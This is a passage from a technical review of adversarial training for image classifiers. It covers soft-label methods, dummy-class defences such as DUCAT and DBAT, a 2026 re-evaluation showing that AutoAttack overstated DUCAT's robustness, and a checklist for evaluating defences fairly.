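To separate the effect of the labels from the rest of adversarial training, Dong and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then ran ordinary training on those fixed images. With a large perturbation budget such as 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. Ordinary training did not lead to overfitting on the original images, or on images with random Gaussian noise as large as 80/255, a level chosen to make the test error comparable.

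The experiment shows that overfitting does not require an attack that changes during training, and that noisy images alone don't cause it. It is weaker evidence about the role of labels because, unlike random noise, an adversarial perturbation adds patterns that a network associates with another class. Those patterns could cause overfitting even in pictures that people would still label correctly. The experiment also used a budget of 16/255, which is twice the usual one.

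Very long training runs provide a second piece of evidence. With a fixed learning rate, a WideResNet-28-5's error on perturbed test images fell, rose and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. Ordinary training often shows this pattern, called double descent, only when many training labels are wrong. A medium-sized network's error fell and then rose, while a small network's error only fell, which also matches ordinary training with wrong labels.

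Wrong labels would also explain why robust accuracy falls so much more than clean accuracy. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) describes experiments in which some training labels were deliberately made wrong. As the share of wrong labels grew, error under PGD rose sharply, while error on unperturbed images rose much more slowly.

### Labels from the network's own predictions

If the right label for a perturbed image is unknown, the network's earlier predictions can serve as an estimate. Self-adaptive training, which Lang Huang and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds up such a label over many epochs. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, it works as follows:

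1. Train with the original labels for a warm-up period, here 90 of 200 epochs.
2. Give each image a target $t$ equal to its one-hot label.
3. After every epoch, update the target to $t \leftarrow \rho\,t + (1-\rho)\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the network's prediction for the unperturbed image.
4. Train with the TRADES loss, using $t$ in place of the label and weighting each image by the largest entry in its target.

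Suppose $\rho$ is 0.9 and, at every epoch, the network assigns a photograph of a cat a probability of 10% for "cat" and 85% for "dog". After one update, the target is 91% cat and 8.5% dog. After five, it is 63% cat and 35% dog. After nine, it is 45% cat and 52% dog, and from then on the network is trained towards its own wrong prediction.

Liu and colleagues measured how often the network's answers for perturbed training images matched the original labels and how often they matched the adapted targets. For hard images, the answers matched the adapted targets much more often than the original labels, while the two rates were close for easy images. The average weight was about 0.4 for the hardest tenth of the images and nearly 1 for the easiest tenth.

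The better match is almost inevitable, because the target is an average of the network's recent answers. It is evidence that self-adaptive training stops forcing the network to fit hard images, but not that the new labels are more accurate. The update may correct the label of a dog that someone mislabelled "cat", but it replaces a correct label with a wrong one if the photograph shows an unusual but clear cat.

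Liu and colleagues also used adaptive targets in the fast form of adversarial training where they had tested lower weights. To save computation, they averaged the predictions for the perturbed images, which training produces anyway. They also mixed 10% of the original one-hot label back into each target. A WideResNet-34 reached 51.17% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.48% for the same fast method with the original labels. A competing method that needs about four times as much computation reached 51.12%. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank as they kept less of the original label.

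The gain is much smaller in full adversarial training. When Lee and colleagues ran the same code with standard PGD training, adaptive targets raised robust accuracy only from 51.81% to 52.87%. The rule that lowers the weight of failed images did far worse. Clean accuracy fell to 25.91%, so its success in fast training does not carry over to PGD training.

Temporal ensembling, like self-adaptive training, averages a network's predictions for an image over epochs and uses the average as a training target. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* applied it to keep networks from memorising one-hot labels.

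### Labels from a teacher

Distillation takes the soft labels from a second network, the teacher, which has already finished training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) gives the usual loss, which in the notation used here is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{CE}}(x',y) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x'),\,q_T(x')\big).$$

The student's prediction for the perturbed image is $p$ and the teacher's is $q$. The subscript $T$ is the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes both predictions less certain. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the teacher counts relative to the original label.

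Tianlong Chen and colleagues combined distillation with weight averaging, in which the final network's parameters are averaged over many points in training. They used one adversarially trained teacher and one ordinarily trained teacher. Dong and colleagues used only an adversarially trained teacher, with the same architecture as the student, and automatically chose the temperature and $\lambda$ that gave the lowest loss on held-out perturbed images. Their theorems suggest that the right temperature improves the labels of images the teacher classifies correctly, and that using $\lambda$ to mix in the original label can improve the labels of images it gets wrong.

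The settings can greatly change the label of a failed example. Suppose the teacher gives a perturbed cat image 10% for cat, 85% for dog and 5% for ship. With Chen and colleagues' recommended fixed settings ($T = 2$, $\lambda = 0.5$), the combined label is 61% cat, 32% dog and 8% ship. With the automatic settings for CIFAR-10 ($T = 1.47$, $\lambda = 0.8$), it is 34% cat, 58% dog and 8% ship, so the student learns mainly "dog".

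These are the accuracies under AutoAttack that Dong and colleagues report for a PreActResNet-18, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training:

| Dataset | PGD-AT | Distillation, fixed settings | Distillation, automatic settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% → 41.42% | 48.76% → 46.33% | 49.05% → 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% → 19.75% | 25.77% → 23.58% | 26.36% → 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% → 15.40% | 17.86% → 17.18% | 18.29% → 18.39% |

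With the automatic settings, robust overfitting almost disappears. The gain over PGD-AT with early stopping, which is the fairer comparison, is only 1.1 to 1.7 points. On CIFAR-10, distillation also lets the student train to the end, where its clean accuracy is 84.47%, compared with 82.67% for the best PGD-AT checkpoint.

The results do not prove that the teacher's labels match the true label distributions. The held-out images used to choose the settings presumably carry their original labels too, since nobody has relabelled them after the attack. The procedure would then match the labels to how often the teacher is right, and a teacher can give a low-confidence prediction for an image that anyone could label without hesitation.

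### Teachers that are too confident

A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to always-failed training images. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 networks (ten runs of each of six methods) and used each network's weights from its most robust epoch. They listed the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified under attack. The list had 8,979 images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10.

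The ten ResNet-18 runs with PGD-AT seem to have had 8,360 failures in common, and about 38% of those images were dropped from the list when the other five methods were added to the comparison. Adding any 50 networks would have removed some. Still, every ResNet-18 failed on the same one image in ten, and a larger network succeeds on most of these. Lee and Chung conclude that the images depend on features that small networks cannot represent, rather than being corrupt. Since these are training images, the larger networks may also have memorised some of them by their best epoch.

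Their theory uses a two-layer student and two classes. Most images contain a feature that the student can learn, and a few contain only one that it cannot. For those few, the student initially gives each class a probability of about 50%. If the teacher also gives 50%, the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. If the teacher is nearly certain, the gradient is close to 0.5, and the student can lower its loss only by memorising random details of the image. Lee and Chung prove that error on new images under attack approaches zero for the student with the uncertain teacher, but is at least about 50% for the student with the nearly certain one, although both have learned the useful feature. One-hot labels have the same effect as the nearly certain teacher.

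The model assumes that the student cannot detect the second feature. It also requires the number of input dimensions to be roughly the square of the number of training images, which would mean billions of dimensions for CIFAR-10. The model is useful because it predicts that a teacher should be uncertain about images on which the student always fails.

To test this, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with images from the always-failed list. Robust test accuracy fell with PGD-AT and with a confident teacher but stayed stable with an uncertain one. They then used both teachers with five distillation methods and averaged the results:

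| Teacher's average entropy on always-failed images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Fall from best epoch to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| 1.882 | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads over the classes. For ten classes, it ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 2.30 for equal probabilities. A value of 0.059 corresponds to about 99% probability on a single class, and 1.882 to an even spread over six or seven classes.

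The ten-point difference is large and held for all five methods. But the two teachers also differ in architecture and training, and the second may be less certain about every image. A cleaner experiment would soften the confident teacher's predictions only on always-failed images. Lee and Chung did find the same relationship across a wider collection of public models, where teachers with higher entropy on failed images had more robust students. The teachers' own robustness was negatively related to that of their students. A developer can check a teacher with little computation by listing the images that one PGD-AT network fails on at its best epoch and measuring the teacher's entropy on those images under PGD-10.

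### Smoothing in proportion to difficulty

Label smoothing needs neither a teacher nor stored predictions. It takes some probability away from the true class and divides it equally among the others. Lee and colleagues adapted it to hard examples in a method called difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS):

1. Train with the original labels until epoch 90, ten epochs before the first cut in the learning rate.
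2. During those epochs, count how often the network misclassifies each image without perturbation.
3. Rescale the counts so that the easiest image has a difficulty $S$ of 0 and the hardest has 1.
4. Choose a floor $F$, the share of the label that the hardest image's true class will keep.
5. Set each image's true-class share to $1-(1-F)S$ and divide the rest equally among the other classes.
6. Continue adversarial training with the new labels.

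With ten classes and a floor of 0.8, the labels are:

| Image | Difficulty | True class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.011 |
| Hardest | 1 | 0.8 | 0.022 |

The experiments used lower floors. On CIFAR-10 the floor was 0.5, so the hardest image's label gave 50% to the true class and 5.6% to each other class. If the network gives that image's true class a probability of 10%, the gradient on the class's logit has a size of 0.40 instead of 0.90, and it reaches zero when the probability is 50%. The timing also matters, because the labels change just before the network would start to memorise the hard images.

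Lee and colleagues count errors on unperturbed images because perturbed ones vary with the training method and the epoch. DPLS can therefore miss the examples it is meant for. An image that the network always gets right before the attack and always gets wrong after it has a difficulty of 0 and keeps its one-hot label. But many images that fail under attack probably also fail without one in some early epochs, so they would get at least a little smoothing.

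The method comes with a theorem that the best true-class share is proportional to the strength of an image's robust feature, but the proof has a gap. In the simplified model, the quantity to minimise is a weighted sum of the shares, and each share must be between 0.5 and 1. This sum is smallest when every share is at one of those limits. The exact solution would therefore keep full labels for some images and give the rest labels with no information, which is the kind of cut-off that DPLS is supposed to avoid. The support for proportional smoothing comes from the experiments instead.

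### How well DPLS works

Lee and colleagues compared DPLS with removing the hardest 10% of the images and with uniform smoothing. For uniform smoothing on CIFAR-10, every true class kept 90% of its label, almost exactly the average under DPLS. These are the accuracies of a WideResNet-28-10 with PGD-AT at 8/255 under A³, the stronger of their two attacks:

| Dataset | Original labels | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
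|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| STL-10 | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

On CIFAR-10, DPLS hardly changed clean accuracy (87.19% to 87.13%), while removal lowered it to 86.44%. With TRADES, DPLS raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 55.19%.

The comparison with uniform smoothing is the most informative, because soft labels could help for reasons unrelated to hard images. For example, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) proves that soft labels tighten the limit on how fast the adversarial loss can change, which could make training more stable. But with nearly the same average amount of smoothing, uniform smoothing gained 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and DPLS gained 2.2, so it matters which images get the softer labels.

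Softening labels also did better than lowering weights. When Lee and colleagues used the same difficulty scores to reduce each image's weight, robust accuracy was 53.20% and clean accuracy 86.10%, both about a point below DPLS.

The settings matter little for robustness. With floors from 0.1 to 0.7, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 53.17% and 54.29%, though clean accuracy fell to 85.20% at the lowest floor. Measuring difficulty for only ten epochs gave a robust accuracy of 53.34%, but clean accuracy was three points lower than with 90 epochs.

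Memorisation is probably only part of the explanation. DPLS gained 1.5 points at a budget of 2/255 (83.04% to 84.51%), although other researchers found no robust overfitting at small budgets.

Lee and colleagues also compared DPLS on CIFAR-10 with the methods that take labels from predictions:

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| Self-adaptive training | 86.94% | 57.52% | 52.94% |
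| Temporal ensembling | 85.83% | 58.31% | 52.84% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 88.28% | 57.93% | 53.49% |
| DPLS | 86.17% | 58.14% | 53.98% |
| DPLS with weight averaging | 87.14% | 60.07% | 55.91% |

DPLS without weight averaging is half a point more accurate under A³ than distillation with weight averaging, but two points less accurate on clean images. The half-point lead is about one standard error for 10,000 test images. When both use weight averaging, DPLS leads by 2.4 points under A³ and trails by 1.1 on clean images. Distillation also requires training teachers first. The PGD-AT row has the same result as the earlier 110-epoch run, while the other methods trained for 200 epochs, so comparisons between the soft-label methods are more reliable than comparisons with the baseline.

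The gains are smaller when the baseline method is stronger. DPLS added 0.55 points to adversarial weight perturbation, which trains with slightly shifted parameters (55.54% to 56.09%), and the same amount to a method that uses a million generated images.

### Softer or sharper labels for hard classes?

CIFAR-10's hard images are mostly animals, so DPLS softens labels most in the hardest classes. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead recommend sharper labels for the classes on which the network does worst, because they see a soft label as weak supervision.

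In their first experiment, they took 20% of the label away from every true class, then changed this to 5% for hard classes and 35% for easy ones. With a ResNet-18, PGD accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average over all classes stayed about the same (52.12% and 52.36%). Their full method distils from a teacher and lowers the temperature for any class where the student's error is high.

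The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because DPLS also helped the hard classes more than the easy ones. Under A³, average accuracy on birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs rose from 35.98% to 39.44%, and on the other five classes from 67.62% to 68.66%. Zhao and colleagues change the balance between classes, whereas DPLS also distinguishes a clear image of a cat from a confusing one. A developer could do both by rescaling difficulty within each class, so that every class gets the same average smoothing and only its own hardest images get soft labels. This version of DPLS might lose some of the gain, however, because removing equal numbers of images from each class had almost no benefit in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

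### When soft labels flatter a weak attack

On SVHN, the result depends heavily on the attack. These are the accuracies with PGD-AT:

| Training on SVHN | PGD | A³ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 52.88% | 35.20% | 17.7 |
| Hardest 10% removed | 55.52% | 40.87% | 14.7 |
| Uniform smoothing | 66.20% | 38.44% | 27.8 |
| DPLS | 76.53% | 42.01% | 34.5 |

DPLS gains almost 24 points under PGD but only 6.8 under A³, and its lead over removal shrinks from 21 points to 1.1. Uniform smoothing scores far better than removal under PGD but worse under A³.

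Lee and colleagues compare the pattern to gradient masking. They had already tried to reduce it by using the soft labels in the training loss but not in the attack. The floor on SVHN was 0.1, so the hardest image's label gave every class 10% and contained no information about the digit.

Smoothing could weaken PGD in much the same way as GAIRAT's weights seem to. A smoothed label gives all the wrong classes equal probability, which encourages the network to give them equal logits. PGD then pushes the input toward all of them at once instead of concentrating on the closest one. An attack that targets one wrong class at a time avoids this problem.

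On CIFAR-10, DPLS barely changed the gap between accuracy under PGD and under A³ (4.4 points, compared with 4.6 for the original labels), so its gain there does not come from weakening PGD alone. On SVHN, a developer who tested only with PGD, the weaker attack, would choose the wrong network. PGD-AT with DPLS is 17 points ahead of TRADES with DPLS under PGD (76.53% and 59.40%), but seven points behind under A³ (42.01% and 49.05%).

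## Giving failed examples classes of their own, and testing whether it worked

Soft labels use only the dataset's existing classes, while DUCAT (dummy classes-based adversarial training) adds new ones for perturbed images. The researchers who counted always-failed test images across four training methods introduced DUCAT in October 2024 and revised the paper in 2025. DUCAT doubles a network's outputs, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has one output for cats and another, a dummy class, for perturbed cats. If the network predicts the dummy class, the final answer is still "cat".

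DUCAT's developers reported higher clean and robust accuracy than 18 earlier methods had reached with networks of similar size. In March 2026, another group tested DUCAT with an attack designed for dummy classes. The highest reported robust accuracy fell by half, to well below that of ordinary adversarial training.

### How DUCAT trains and predicts

With $C$ original classes, the network has $2C$ outputs, and the dummy for class $y$ is output $y+C$. Only the last layer of the network grows. For each training image $x$, DUCAT works as follows:

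1. Run PGD to find the perturbed image $x'$.
2. Label the clean image with a share $\beta_1$ for its original class and $1-\beta_1$ for the dummy.
3. Label the perturbed image with a share $\beta_2$ for the dummy and $1-\beta_2$ for the original class.
4. Add the two cross-entropy losses, with weight $\alpha$ for the clean image and $1-\alpha$ for the perturbed one.

The loss for one image is therefore

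$$-\alpha\big[\beta_1\log p_y(x)+(1-\beta_1)\log p_{y+C}(x)\big]-(1-\alpha)\big[\beta_2\log p_{y+C}(x')+(1-\beta_2)\log p_y(x')\big].$$

The default settings are $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta_1 = 0.75$ and $\beta_2 = 1$. With three classes, the labels for a cat are:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Ship | Dummy cat | Dummy dog | Dummy ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
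| Perturbed cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The developers call these labels two-hot because two entries can be above zero, one for a class and one for its dummy. With the default settings, only the clean image's label has two entries above zero.

Suppose the network gives the clean cat 60% for cat and 20% for dummy cat, and gives the perturbed cat 20% for cat and 50% for dummy cat. The clean loss is $-0.75\log 0.6-0.25\log 0.2 = 0.79$ and the perturbed loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$, so the total loss, which is their average, is 0.74.

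At prediction time, a program takes the highest of the $2C$ outputs. If that output is a dummy, the program reports the original class paired with it. The perturbed cat above, with 50% for dummy cat, therefore counts as correct. This mapping happens outside the network, which mattered a great deal for testing.

On CIFAR-10, training with dummy classes starts at epoch 105 of 130, after ordinary adversarial training. A developer could also add DUCAT to an existing robust network for a few epochs. Across four training methods, DUCAT lengthened each epoch by about 13% on average.

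### Why the developers split the labels

DUCAT's developers first tried hard labels, which assigned clean images entirely to the original classes and perturbed images entirely to the dummy classes. Accuracy was surprisingly high on clean images and under PGD-10, but it collapsed under AutoAttack. They concluded that the network had overfitted the PGD-10 examples from training, and that the labels of clean and perturbed images need to be linked. The default version links them by assigning 25% of each clean image's label to the dummy class.

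The starting epoch also had a large effect. When DUCAT started at epoch 100 instead of 105, accuracy under AutoAttack was up to 20 points lower than under PGD-10. So even with two-hot labels, the network could easily learn to resist the training attack without becoming robust. Starting at epoch 120 left too little time to learn, which lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

### The reported gains

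The developers added DUCAT to the same four methods that they had used to count always-failed examples. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Clean accuracy, without → with DUCAT | AutoAttack accuracy, without → with DUCAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.92% → 88.81% | 46.74% → 58.61% |
| TRADES | 79.67% → 77.74% | 47.62% → 48.17% |
| MART | 77.93% → 80.65% | 46.70% → 50.18% |
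| Consistency-AT | 83.42% → 89.51% | 47.72% → 57.18% |

With PGD-AT, DUCAT appeared to recover about half of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses, while adding 12 points of robustness. If the robustness figure were right, the DUCAT network would withstand attacks on at least 1,187 test images that the untreated network fails on.

Robustness improved much less on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, PGD-AT gained 14 points of clean accuracy but only 0.2 points under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet-28-10, it gained almost 15 points of clean accuracy but lost 1.4 points under AutoAttack.

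TRADES benefited least. The developers suggest this is because its training attack searches for the perturbations that change the network's output most, whatever the label. The resulting images gather near decision boundaries and may not form a recognisable dummy class.

### An earlier defence that split classes

Two months before DUCAT appeared, Levi and Kontorovich (2024) proposed double boundary adversarial training (DBAT), a defence with the same basic structure, in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*. DBAT also gives each class an adversarial twin and maps the twin back to the original class at prediction time. It uses hard labels and weights clean and perturbed images equally.

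DBAT differs mainly in how it makes its training examples. PGD pushes each image towards a randomly chosen class, which may be any original or adversarial class except the image's own class and its adversarial counterpart. Levi and Kontorovich chose random targets because they wanted more varied examples and because an attack without a target might move an image into its own adversarial class.

They support the split with a bound from learning theory. The VC dimension, $V$, measures how complicated a boundary a family of classifiers can draw. With $k$ classes, $n$ training images and a probability $\delta$ that the bound fails, the gap between training and test error is at most proportional to

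$$\sqrt{\frac{V+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Splitting each class in two doubles the number of classes, $k$. If it also allows boundaries with half the VC dimension, $V$, the bound shrinks by about 29% for $V = 1000$, $k = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Doubling $k$ adds little because the bound depends on it only through a logarithm. But the argument assumes that the perturbations are fixed before training, whereas PGD adapts them to the network at every step. It also covers ordinary errors, not errors under attack, and Levi and Kontorovich offer it only as a reason to think the approach is plausible.

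Their tests were stricter than those for DUCAT. They ran AutoAttack with three kinds of attacker: one who ignores the mapping, one who knows a mapping exists but has to guess which, and one who uses the exact mapping.

| Dataset | DBAT, mapping ignored | DBAT, mapping guessed | DBAT, exact mapping | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.31% | 47.82% | 40.08% | 51.52% |
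| SVHN | 56.60% | 48.58% | 40.49% | 45.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.16% | 20.87% | 18.17% | 24.12% |

On SVHN, the same DBAT network scores 11 points higher than standard adversarial training if the attacker ignores the mapping, but almost five points lower if the attacker uses it.

Levi and Kontorovich used the attacker with the exact mapping for their main results, although they call it the least realistic of the three, since a defender could keep the mapping private or change it at any time. Changing the mapping gave no protection once the attacker knew about the change. When they combined each pair by sum or mean instead of taking the maximum, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39.81% with the sum and 39.93% with the mean.

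DBAT trades robustness for higher clean accuracy, which may suit some uses. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.01%, compared with 85.10% for standard adversarial training and 95.43% for ordinary training. Developers can adjust this balance by changing the weight on perturbed images. Using eight times the usual weight raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 45.91% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.56%. Training began to diverge at weights above 10.

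DBAT's results also weaken the case for two-hot labels. A network trained with hard labels kept 40% accuracy against an attacker who used the exact mapping, so hard labels alone don't necessarily cause a collapse. DBAT's random targets may have prevented a collapse, but DBAT also used a larger network, averaged its parameters over training and cut patches out of the training images.

### Why AutoAttack overrates dummy classes

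An attack on an ordinary classifier succeeds when any other class gets a higher logit than the true one, and AutoAttack uses this condition. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* that it is wrong for DUCAT.

Take a perturbed cat with a logit of 2.0 for cat, 2.5 for dummy cat and 1.8 for the highest of the other outputs. AutoAttack compares 2.0 with 2.5, finds a margin of −0.5 and records a success. The deployed program maps dummy cat back to "cat" and gives the right answer. An attack on the deployed program succeeds only if

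$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+C})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+C\}} z_i < 0,$$

where $z$ is the vector of $2C$ logits. In this example the left-hand side is 2.5 − 1.8 = 0.7, so the attack has not succeeded. It would have to make some other output, such as dog or dummy dog, higher than both outputs for the cat.

The error makes the defence look stronger. AutoAttack runs its four attacks one after another and skips any image that an earlier attack has beaten. An image that crosses into its own dummy class counts as beaten, so the remaining attacks never try it. The evaluator then applies the mapping and counts the image as correctly classified, although the search for a real error stopped early.

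DUCAT's training makes this outcome likely. The target for a clean cat image is 75% cat and 25% dummy cat, so the two logits need to differ by only $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, while the target for every other output is zero. For an attack that only has to stop the network from choosing "cat", dummy cat will usually be the easiest alternative to reach.

The developers considered an attacker who can see all $2C$ outputs, but assumed that this attacker would not know which dummy belongs to which class, because the mapping is stored outside the network and a developer could list the dummies in any order. This secrecy is weak because the network is trained to give each clean image a probability of about 25% for the dummy of its class, so the outputs for a few ordinary photographs would reveal the pairs.

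### The 2026 re-evaluation

Yu and colleagues built an adaptive attack, DAWA, around the correct condition and tested three versions of DUCAT on two datasets at 8/255. The table compares their results with the AutoAttack accuracies of the same training methods without DUCAT. AutoAttack uses the correct condition for a network without dummy classes.

| Dataset and method | Without DUCAT | With DUCAT, under DAWA | Difference |
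|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 46.74% | 29.52% | −17.2 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 39.83% | −6.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 47.72% | 31.32% | −16.4 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 25.02% | 10.55% | −14.5 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 17.33% | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 25.39% | 14.21% | −11.2 |

DUCAT lowered robust accuracy in all six comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the versions with the largest reported gains also had the most overstated robustness. With PGD-AT, the reported gain was 11.9 points and robustness was overstated by 29.1 points. With MART, the figures were 3.5 and 10.4.

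DAWA's objective explains the difference, not extra computation. These results come from a 1,000-step version of DAWA, but a 100-step version had already brought PGD-AT with DUCAT down to 32.01%. AutoAttack uses more steps than either, about 4,900. A generic 100-step attack left the same network at 65.14%. According to Yu and colleagues, that attack usually gives results close to AutoAttack's.

Differences between training runs can't account for it either. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the same four untreated baselines with their spread over three runs. For PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, the spread under AutoAttack was 0.37 points.

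A chart near the start of the re-evaluation gives 26.42% under DAWA and 56.80% under AutoAttack for PGD-AT with DUCAT, while the main results give 29.52% and 58.61%. Yu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but both pairs of figures support the same conclusion. They also did not test DUCAT with TRADES. That combination's reported gain under AutoAttack was only 0.6 points, so a small overstatement would erase it.

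The improvement in clean accuracy is real, since it doesn't depend on any attack, but it comes with a large loss of robustness. PGD-AT with DUCAT has 88.81% clean accuracy and 29.52% robust accuracy. Friendly adversarial training, which shortens its attacks, reached 87.97% and 43.90% with the same architecture, so its clean accuracy is less than one point lower and its robust accuracy is about 14 points higher.

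PGD-AT defends about 4,674 of the 10,000 test images without DUCAT and about 2,952 with it, so at least 1,722 images must have changed from defended to failed. DUCAT may still have rescued some always-failed images, but nobody has reported how many.

DUCAT also comes close to testing whether some examples always fail because clean and perturbed images must share a label. It relaxes that requirement while keeping the network, the training images and the budget the same. Its apparent success was the best evidence that clean and perturbed images should not share a class, but under a suitable attack, the network defends fewer images than before. DUCAT therefore does not support the shared label as an explanation, though another way of relaxing the requirement might work better.

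### Warning signs in the original results

Two of the developers' experiments had already suggested a problem. In one, they used PGD-10 to push each image towards a randomly chosen original class, which makes it harder for the attack to end in the image's own dummy class.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary PGD-10, without → with DUCAT | PGD-10 with random targets, without → with DUCAT |
|---|---|---|
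| PGD-AT | 51.81% → 65.10% | 73.02% → 70.23% |
| Consistency-AT | 53.20% → 66.83% | 74.26% → 72.41% |

The developers stressed that the targeted attack was weaker than the ordinary one, so the ordinary attack remained the worst case. But comparing the networks under the same attack is also useful. With PGD-AT, DUCAT is 13 points ahead under the ordinary attack but almost three points behind when the attack targets a real class. Random targets make a weak attack because they try only one wrong class per image, often an unlikely one, but they still removed DUCAT's advantage.

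The other experiment used larger budgets. At 32/255, where an attacker can change each value by an eighth of its full range, the PGD-AT network had 0.39% accuracy under AutoAttack without DUCAT and 6.74% with it. The developers took this as evidence that DUCAT generalises to unfamiliar attacks. But accuracy that stays above zero at very large budgets is also a familiar sign that an attack is failing, and the dummy classes are an obvious reason why it might fail here.

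### What DUCAT's developers did next

Five of DUCAT's developers wrote *Robust Alignment*, which appeared in April 2026, the month after the re-evaluation. Its main text contains no response to the re-evaluation, and its comparison tables leave out DUCAT. The omission may not be a concession, because Wang and Liu, who also worked on DUCAT, had already left it out of their comparison tables in August 2025.

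The new method, RAAT, goes back to the original classes. It perturbs images near the decision boundary less. It also makes two copies of each image, cropped or flipped differently, and attacks both. It then penalizes the network if its output for a blend of the attacked copies differs from the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked copies.

The approach grew out of an experiment on images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 can flip. When Wang and colleagues reduced the training perturbations for these images to 0.8/255 or zero, robust accuracy hardly changed. Reducing them for all the other images badly damaged robustness. This suggests that how the most fragile images are treated matters less than the debate over their weights implies. However, these images may be a small minority, in which case changing their perturbations could have little effect.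 A fairer control would make the same change to an equal number of other images.

RAAT's gains are far smaller than those first reported for DUCAT. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT reaches 83.69% accuracy on clean images and 47.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for PGD-AT. It beats Consistency-AT by 0.27 points on clean images and 0.22 under AutoAttack, about as much as results vary between runs.

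### How to test any treatment

DUCAT is an extreme case of a common problem. GAIRAT lost its advantage when an attacker rescaled the logits, and softer labels on SVHN looked far better under PGD than under a stronger attack. A developer who wants to know whether a treatment works can test it as follows:

1. **Write down the complete prediction rule.** It should include everything between the image and the final answer, such as a mapping, an average over several networks or a random step. Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the attack's own stopping condition should all use this rule.
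2. **Design an attack for that rule.** Assume that the attacker knows it. Run AutoAttack as well, with its success condition corrected if necessary.
3. **Combine the attacks image by image.** An image counts as defended only if it survives all of them. If one attack beats images 1 to 5 out of ten and another beats images 4 to 8, each gives 50% robust accuracy, but the network defends only two images.
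4. **Look for signs of a failing attack.** Accuracy should approach zero as the budget grows. If a treatment's advantage disappears when the attack aims at particular classes, the ordinary attack is probably missing errors.
5. **Train a fair baseline.** It needs the same architecture, images, augmentation and amount of training, and its own best checkpoint. Comparing a treated network with the last epoch of PGD-AT can add about six points to the apparent gain through robust overfitting alone.
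6. **Choose checkpoints with the right attack.** DUCAT's developers kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10, which may favour networks that are best at diverting PGD into dummy classes. The choice should use held-out images and the attack from the second step.
7. **Repeat the training.** Three runs of each method are enough to show whether a gain of half a point is larger than the usual variation.

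These steps give a reliable difference in accuracy, but a treatment for always-failed examples also has to show which examples it helped. Here is a made-up result for 10,000 test images:

| | Defended with treatment | Failed with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Defended by baseline | 4,000 | 700 |
| Failed with baseline | 900 | 4,400 |

Robust accuracy rises from 47% to 49%. Under attack, the new network correctly classifies 900 images that the old one got wrong and misclassifies 700 that the old one got right, for a net gain of 200. Because both networks are tested on the same images, only these 1,600 changes contribute to the sampling error of the difference, which is about 0.4 percentage points. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of test images, though it could still come from a lucky training run.

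Some images would enter or leave the failed group even without a treatment. If 700 images also leave and 700 enter in a second baseline run with a different random start, most of the changes in the table are ordinary variation. The developer should publish that comparison beside the main one, and break down both by class and by whether the network was right before the attack. Without the breakdown by class, a treatment that improves results on trucks but worsens them on cats could appear to help hard images in general.

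The same control matters when testing on a list of always-failed images. Some images are on the list only because every network in the original comparison happened to fail on them, and a new network will get a few of them right by chance. Suppose the list has 4,000 images, the treated network defends 500 of them and a new baseline network defends 300. The treatment then accounts for about 200 of the defended images, not 500. A developer should finalize the list before training either network and use the same attacks on both.
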